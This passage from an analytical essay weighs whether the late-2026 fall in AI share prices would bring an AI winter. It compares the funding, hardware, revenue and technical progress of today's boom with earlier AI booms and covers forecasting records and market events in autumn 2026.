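The index picks up many well-known bubbles, but the journalism behind it contains many false alarms. Roush (2026), in *Business journalists and bubbles*, quotes a *Financial Times* summary according to which the articles imply, on average, a 20 percent chance of a major market collapse within six months, and never less than 12 percent. The real frequency was 5.7 percent, according to *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state media outlet Sputnik.

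"The press cries wolf all the time," Grotteria said. "But sometimes, the wolf does come." The researchers therefore check whether the warnings are louder than usual. Sputnik reports that a crash followed whenever the index rose above 40 to 50 percent.

This is a sensible correction, but 97 percent is the highest of three results. The other two models give a probability of around 40 percent, which is still far above the historical average. The result varies so much between models that it is much more uncertain than 97 percent suggests. The articles also end in 2013, so the 2026 value depends on how well the researchers could extend the index past them. And a language model trained on modern text has learned how the railway mania ended, so its scores for old articles could reflect hindsight that readers at the time didn't have.

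The study's headline is also stronger than its numbers support. *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026), published on the business school's website, presents the study as a reason for leaders to prepare for a crash. But the 97 percent figure is the probability that a bubble exists, not that it will burst soon. The figure is even less suited to predicting an AI winter, because the index behind it includes no data on research grants or on what AI systems can do.

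### Forecasts of AI progress

While these writers were warning about prices, most forecasters were underestimating the technology. In October 2026 Todd, who writes about AI and careers, reviewed 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts did better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took six to eighteen.

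Some forecasts were far off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He also reports that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted something like this in July 2025, and Marcus had dismissed it as "pure fantasy". Todd had also thought it unlikely, putting the chance at 7 percent by the end of 2027.

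Todd was already bullish before these results, and he chose which forecasts to revisit, so his sample is not neutral. He does report forecasts that were not too slow. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. But forecasts of capabilities were too slow so consistently that his selection probably does not explain the pattern.

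The results are strong evidence against a technical stall up to autumn 2026. Share prices could still fall, because they depend on what investors had already priced in. Todd published in late October and Marcus was writing about the crash within three weeks, but both can be right.

### Forecasts that cannot fail

Piekniewski wrote in 2018 that predicting an AI winter is like predicting a stock market crash, because nobody can tell exactly when it will come but it almost certainly will at some point. That may be true, but it is a very weak claim. He set no deadline, so no number of good years can prove him wrong. Even someone who thinks a winter is unlikely each year can agree with him. If a winter had only a 10 percent chance of starting in any given year, the chance of at least one within 20 years would be 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88 percent.

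If a forecast doesn't say how a winter would be measured, almost any bad news can count as a success. In August 2025, *'It's almost tragic'* (Lichtenberg, 2025) described the backlash after OpenAI's disappointing GPT-5 launch as "validating" Marcus. Nine months later, investors were discussing trillion-dollar listings. Poor product launches happen every year, so one alone doesn't show that a winter has started.

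When forecasts include dates and probabilities, they can be scored in a way that penalizes being early. A common method, the Brier score, averages (*p* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 percent earns 0.25. Suppose a crash comes in the last of four years. A forecaster who gave it an 80 percent chance every year scores (3 × 0.64 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.49, while one who said 25 percent every year scores about 0.19. The first forecaster can truthfully say that the crash came as predicted, but still scores worse than someone who said 50 percent every year.

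## How today's boom differs from the earlier ones and how it does not

Forecasters' records are little help with step 3 of the argument, the claim that today's boom resembles the earlier ones in the respects that matter. Haigh's three reasons for AI's early fragility offer a better test: the field had no commercial product, it needed expensive computers, and it depended on very few funders. Haigh also compares the two eras directly in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a column from early 2025. Five of the twelve rows in his table bear on funding:

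| | 20th-century AI | 21st-century AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hype | Huge | Spectacular |
| Computers | The fastest available | The fastest available |
| Where the work happens | Mostly universities | Mostly companies |
| Who pays | Governments | Investors |
| Use | Rare outside the laboratory | Wide, on big technology companies' platforms |

### A product that customers pay for

In early 2025 Haigh doubted that generative AI had supplied the missing product. He wrote that few if any companies had shown major savings from it, and he attributed the investment boom to faith in AGI.

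Sales have since grown very large. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion in late November. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, which brings the two companies' combined annual rate to roughly $118 billion. When Marcus asked in 2023 whether generative AI might be a dud, he put its revenue in the "hundreds of millions" of dollars. If he meant between $200 million and $900 million, the two companies' combined revenue is now about 130 to 590 times as large.

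The $118 billion mixes two accounting methods, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI does not. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, 2026) reports that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI used Anthropic's method. If both companies' sales were counted that way, the total would be about $138 billion, which makes little difference to the comparison with 2023.

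Expert systems had paying customers too, so revenue alone does not distinguish today's boom. But deep learning, like databases, does not require every customer to employ rare specialists. Haigh says that programmers with only a vague idea of how the algorithms work can add them to an application, and that cloud services let them offer the result to many people.

The case against today's developers concerns their spending. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent over the previous quarter, after 144 percent the quarter before. Even the slower rate would multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year, but Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That equals thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter level. Dong (董) reported in October, in the Chinese-language *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, that a draft of the company's stock-market filing had shown commitments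 of more than $500 billion.

OpenAI's annualized revenue barely changed in October and November. The company is behind its internal targets for the fourth quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic both operate at a loss, but OpenAI's is far larger. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, so revenue covered slightly less than half of OpenAI's costs. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, so revenue covered about 97 percent of its costs. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes.

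AI now has the commercial product it lacked in the 1960s and 1970s, but developers do not yet earn enough revenue to meet their commitments. Schank's warning about delays still applies, because a developer with fixed computing bills could run out of money before its sales catch up.

### Computers that cost more than ever

AI has come to depend more on expensive machines. The Nvidia chips for a one-gigawatt data center cost about $50 billion to $60 billion, according to Dong in *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债！*, a report from October. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because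 newer chips are better at running them.

This hardware could protect the field after a crash. If each year's sales are 2.5 times the previous year's, the latest year accounts for about 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold. If everyone stopped buying chips tomorrow, the world would still have about 2.5 times the capacity it had a year ago, less whatever had worn out. Bankrupt owners would probably sell or rent their machines cheaply, and researchers who cannot afford them today might benefit.

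The protection would not last long, though. Chips lose value much faster than buildings, as Dong points out, and some borrowers have used them as collateral. Some of these deals combine short-term bank loans with leases of 15 to 19 years, so the borrowers are counting on refinancing between 2028 and 2032, and if they cannot, the lenders will be left with old chips.

CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia chips and rents out access to them, shows how quickly lenders can change their minds. It issued bonds in June 2026 at a yield of 9.675 percent, but by mid-October investors wanted about 15 percent to hold them, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The company had reported $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June.

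The whole industry needs far more revenue than it has. Ma (2026), in *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?*, cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that owners of AI data centers must take in $8.5 trillion through 2030 to cover their spending, their financing costs and a 12 percent return. That is $1.7 trillion a year over five years, about fourteen times what Anthropic and OpenAI earn now. Data centers have other customers and both developers are likely to grow, but the gap is very wide.

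A cheap substitute could also hurt the owners of these machines and their lenders, as ordinary workstations hurt the makers of Lisp machines. Investors feared this in early 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek made them doubt that developers needed so much hardware. A substitute would, however, help anyone who wanted to use or study AI. The buildings and chips would help researchers for a few years after a crash, but the debt makes a crash more likely.

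### A few large payers

Investors have replaced governments as the main funders of AI, but the money is still concentrated in a few organizations. Dong reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the other largest cloud companies expect capital spending of about $700 billion in 2026. Together with data-center owners and AI infrastructure projects, these companies had sold at least $360 billion of bonds by October, which was 5.8 percent of all bonds sold worldwide and three times the previous year's share.

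Thousands of funds own those bonds, which looks safer than relying on one defense agency. But Steven Kohlenstein, a bond manager at T. Rowe Price whom Dong quotes, says the risks increasingly come from a small group of companies in the same AI investment cycle. Funds that hold different bonds could therefore all want to sell at once.

Circular financing ties these companies together more closely. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a data-center company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker records $10 billion in sales and owns a stake in its customer, but no outside buyer has paid anything yet. If people later rent the chips at a good price, the investment is an ordinary way to help a customer expand. If they don't, the chipmaker's sales fall and its stake loses value at the same time.

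Nvidia, the main example, owns shares in CoreWeave and in August 2026 launched a $500 billion platform for financing computing power. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia, AI stock prices suffer as CEO Jensen Huang steps down* describes the company as financing infrastructure built around its own chips. Some of the demand for those chips therefore depends on Nvidia continuing to invest, so chip sales are a poor measure of what final customers will pay.

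The heads of the cloud companies and Nvidia, and the investors who lend to them, now have the role that Schank gave to senior officials in Washington. Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers shows how quickly those investors' opinions can change. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that the share of managers holding more technology stock than their benchmark exceeded the share holding less by 37 percentage points in October and by only 12 in November. Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that 34 percent of managers named an AI bubble as the biggest risk to the world economy, up from 23 percent a month earlier.

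The same managers were worried, but they still held more technology stock than usual, and only 3 percent predicted a recession. Unlike the agencies that funded early AI, the cloud companies have large incomes from other businesses, so they can pay for research even when lenders will not, if their executives still want it. On this third test, today's boom resembles the earlier ones more than the switch from governments to investors suggests, though its largest funders are much richer.

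### Use and technical progress

People outside laboratories now use AI on a scale that expert systems never approached. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with the company's agent, Muse, in a month and a half (*Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, CNA, 2026). Some of them may not use Muse regularly, but the figure covers only one product in two countries.

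Early AI programs mostly worked on toy problems. Haigh recalls that as a student in the early 1990s he learned database methods that worked just as well on real problems, while the search methods from his AI classes "would collapse if used in earnest".

Haigh suspected that chatbots had a similar weakness. He tested ChatGPT with the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host opens another door to show a goat, and the contestant may then switch. Switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds, and ChatGPT explained this well. Haigh then wrote six variations, each with a word or two changed so that switching no longer helped. In one, the host's door revealed the car. ChatGPT recommended switching every time, and Haigh concluded that it was imitating the many explanations of the puzzle in its training data.

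Results from 2026 are much harder to explain in this way. The FrontierMath benchmark consists of problems that mathematicians wrote specially for it. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, in July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5 percent on it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026.

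ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how unfamiliar, game-like environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

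The gap between those two scores shows that the setup still matters a lot, and a game is also a small world. But Haigh's test suggested that chatbots could not solve new problems, and the open mathematical problems that Todd lists were not benchmarks. This is the clearest difference between today's boom and the earlier ones. The combinatorial explosion that stopped symbolic programs from scaling up has no obvious counterpart so far.

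### AI shares in autumn 2026

American share prices reached a record in October 2026 and then mostly fell. By November 11, Nvidia had fallen 32 percent in 24 trading days, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia faces $470 billion two-day wipeout*. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, dropped 4.4 percent on November 5 alone. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, puts that day's losses at $3 trillion and attributes them to fears that newly elected Democratic governors would pause data center construction. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) adds that investors were also questioning the prices of AI shares.

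Nvidia then announced on November 12 that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after 33 years and that its finance chief, Colette Kress, would stand in. The resignation followed a scandal over Huang's affair with a woman whom US officials had accused of ties to Chinese intelligence. On November 23 Huang unexpectedly returned, and Nvidia's shares rose 31.5 percent in a day. They were down 5.9 percent early the next morning, when Associated Press' *Wall Street's sugar high quickly disappears* (2026) listed doubtful profits, high interest rates and possible limits on data centers as the industry's remaining problems.

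Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reports that AI shares recovered some of their losses around the start of December. They then fell again, and with an hour of trading left on December 4, Nvidia was down 8.1 percent and CoreWeave 12 percent. Investors had just read that OpenAI was missing its targets. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reports that they had also heard Nvidia would probably delay its quarterly filing, and that Oracle's shares sank to their lowest in more than three years. More companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day, so the losses were mostly confined to technology.

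The size of the jump in Nvidia's shares when Huang returned suggests that concerns about the company's leadership caused part of their earlier fall. But the decline began before the scandal affected the shares and resumed after his return, so the scandal cannot explain all of the decline.

Borrowing had become harder by October. Dong reports that Société Générale and two large Japanese banks had grown more cautious about lending to data centers. All four of the riskier data-center bond issues since July had sold at a discount. But no major deal had collapsed, and companies were paying more to keep building.

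Ma lists earlier moments since 2022, including the DeepSeek scare, when investors thought the boom was ending but shares went on to new records. "How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine," asked Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management. These false alarms are a reason to be cautious about calling this fall the end of the boom. They are not evidence that the boom will continue, because investors also heard plenty of false alarms before the crash of 2000.

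### Why a crash need not bring a winter

Haigh expects investors to be disappointed even if generative AI lives up to the hype, because investors in the most fashionable technologies usually are. Railroads transformed the United States, but European investors paid for far too many of them in the second half of the 1800s. Many of the companies struggled, and J. P. Morgan built his fortune by consolidating them cheaply in the 1880s.

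Internet use also kept growing after the dot-com crash, and the businesses that survived had more users to sell to. Investors had been right that the internet would matter, but they had paid too much for shares in internet-related companies. In March 2000 Cisco, which makes networking equipment, briefly became the most valuable company in the world. When Haigh wrote his column, it was no longer among the top fifty, although its sales and profits were higher than in 2000.

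AI share prices could fall sharply without customers giving up the technology. Even if prices halved, people could still use today's models, and companies that found them useful would have good reason to keep paying for them. In the late 1980s, by contrast, customers stopped buying expert systems.

The comparison works less well for research. A railroad can carry trains for decades on track that bankrupt investors paid for, and early websites were cheap to run. Better AI models require new training runs, and investors pay for much of this. OpenAI spends about $2.10 for every dollar it takes in. If it could no longer raise money, it would have to roughly double its revenue or halve its costs. Research would be an obvious place to cut, because existing models bring in money now and the next one won't until later. A fall in share prices could then reduce research funding and stall technical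 progress.

Researchers might also have fewer places to continue AI work in a downturn than they did in the 1990s, when IBM and Bell Labs kept making progress. Haigh observes that such companies once ran laboratories much like universities, whereas most leading technology companies now fund only work with a direct link to possible products. If they applied that rule more strictly after a crash, the riskier ideas that Marcus and Schank worried about would probably lose funding first.

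Anthropic is less exposed than OpenAI because its revenue already covers nearly all of its operating costs, but it has made commitments based on becoming a much larger business. The biggest cloud companies could keep the research going with profits from their other businesses, but their shareholders may not want them to. In Bank of America's November survey, only 16 percent of fund managers wanted companies in general to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020, and 52 percent expected at least one of the large cloud companies to announce a cut within six months.
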